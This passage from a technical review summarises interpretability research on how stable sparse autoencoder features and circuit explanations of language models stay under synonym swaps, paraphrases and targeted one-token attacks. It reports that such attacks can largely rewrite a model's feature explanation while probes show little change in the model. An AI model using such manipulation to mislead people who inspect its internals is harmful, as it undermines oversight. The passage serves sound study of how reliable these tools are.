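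The tests covered Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B, on harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art and science. An untargeted change of one token typically left only 20% to 30% of the strongest features in place. A targeted change nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. For example, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a headline about a runner from 27% to 61%.

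Single features were also easy to manipulate. In the main tests, the attacks changed the state of over 60% of the chosen features, and about 90% when the goal was to turn them off. The attacks consistently failed only at turning on the features that were least active in the original text, probably because many of these never activate on any text.

To check that the model itself had not changed much, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect one broad property from the activations, such as whether a headline was about business. After the attacks, the probes missed this property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The model's summaries of the texts sometimes changed but rarely mentioned the new token.

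These checks are weaker than requiring nearly identical outputs. A headline can still be about business after its details change. Many of the replacement tokens also make no sense in context. In "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", "UITableView" is a term from iPhone programming, so a faithful list of features should probably include something about software. The attacks show that a stray token can dominate the explanation, but they don't show that the features are inaccurate descriptions of the model.

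A test with ordinary synonyms is closer to the word swaps in earlier sections. Replacing one word with a synonym left 66% to 73% of the strongest features in place, and Li and colleagues consider a loss of around 30% too high. The replacement never switched any of the individual features chosen for the test, but these were among the most or least active ones, so they would have been the hardest to switch by accident. An explanation based on a few very strong features may stay much the same after a synonym swap even if the full list doesn't.

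### Why features drop out

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably a feature activates on new texts that resemble the ones it normally responds to, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. Most of the 2,061 features they examined activated reliably. But of 1,347 features with a clear meaning, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor test texts did not cause these failures, since people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its usual texts, compared with 83% for real examples.

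Autoencoders with more features were less reliable on average. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced a similar problem to how some autoencoders choose which features to keep. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores. If $k$ is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, a paraphrase that lowers the second score by 0.2 replaces that feature with the third. The credit in the earlier two-word model jumped in the same way.

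In GPT-2, features nearest the cutoff disappeared after a paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 made the autoencoder rebuild the activations more accurately but lowered a rare feature's chance of surviving a paraphrase from 0.645 to 0.497. The total number of features had little effect. Common features were much more stable than rare ones.

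Huang and colleagues then trained the autoencoder to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competing features in a paraphrase. This raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.83 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy in rebuilding the activations. It is the closest parallel here to the training methods for small classifiers, but it changes only the autoencoder, so it can't make the language model's answers harder to attack. Some rare features may also represent particular words or grammatical forms, and these should disappear when a paraphrase removes those words or forms.

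### Does the computation itself change?

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word to questions and examined the features that influenced three small models' answers. On easy science questions, adding a polite word such as "please" roughly doubled the average activation of the features most sensitive to such changes. But the researchers had selected these features because their activation varied most between versions of the prompt, so a large change was likely. One of the most active features after adding "please" was a feature for "please". The researchers also did not hold the answers fixed, and accuracy often fell.

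Studies of circuits, the model components and connections that produce an output, disagree about the effect of rewording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that circuits overlapped substantially when prompts shared a template, but almost not at all between two templates for the same task. This suggests that the model computes its answer differently when the template changes, because ordinary variation would also have reduced the overlap within each template.

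*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* found the opposite for reworded rating instructions. In one comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, the original and reworded circuits shared 74.9% of their connections by the Jaccard index. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared only 65% to 70%, so the rewording had no effect beyond normal variation. The results may differ because this study traced each circuit over many examples, which could hide differences between individual prompts, whereas the study of templates traced a circuit for every prompt.

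Other results suggest that part of the computation stays the same. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), features behaved consistently across several wordings with the same answer, scoring above 0.90 for stability in every subject area. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that circuits for one concept shared a core of important features across prompts but differed in their peripheral features. A rewording may therefore change many minor features without changing the ones that determine the answer. To confirm this for a given prompt, one would have to switch off the features that differ and check that the answer stays the same.

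### What carries over from small classifiers

All three kinds of explanation also need a baseline. Written reasons need repeated runs on the same prompt, and circuits need a comparison between two samples of the same data. Redundancy also matters here, and may matter more than it does for text classifiers, because long prompts often repeat the same fact in instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns.

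None of these studies tests whether a language model that keeps its answer but changes its explanation is more likely to fail on a later prompt. They also don't test whether adversarial training, or a method like FLAT, would make a large model's explanations more stable.

The strongest models are closed, so outsiders can't compute gradients or read features from them. Outsiders can still delete parts of a prompt and compare the answers, or compare the model's written explanations. Studies of model internals mostly use open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for much larger ones.
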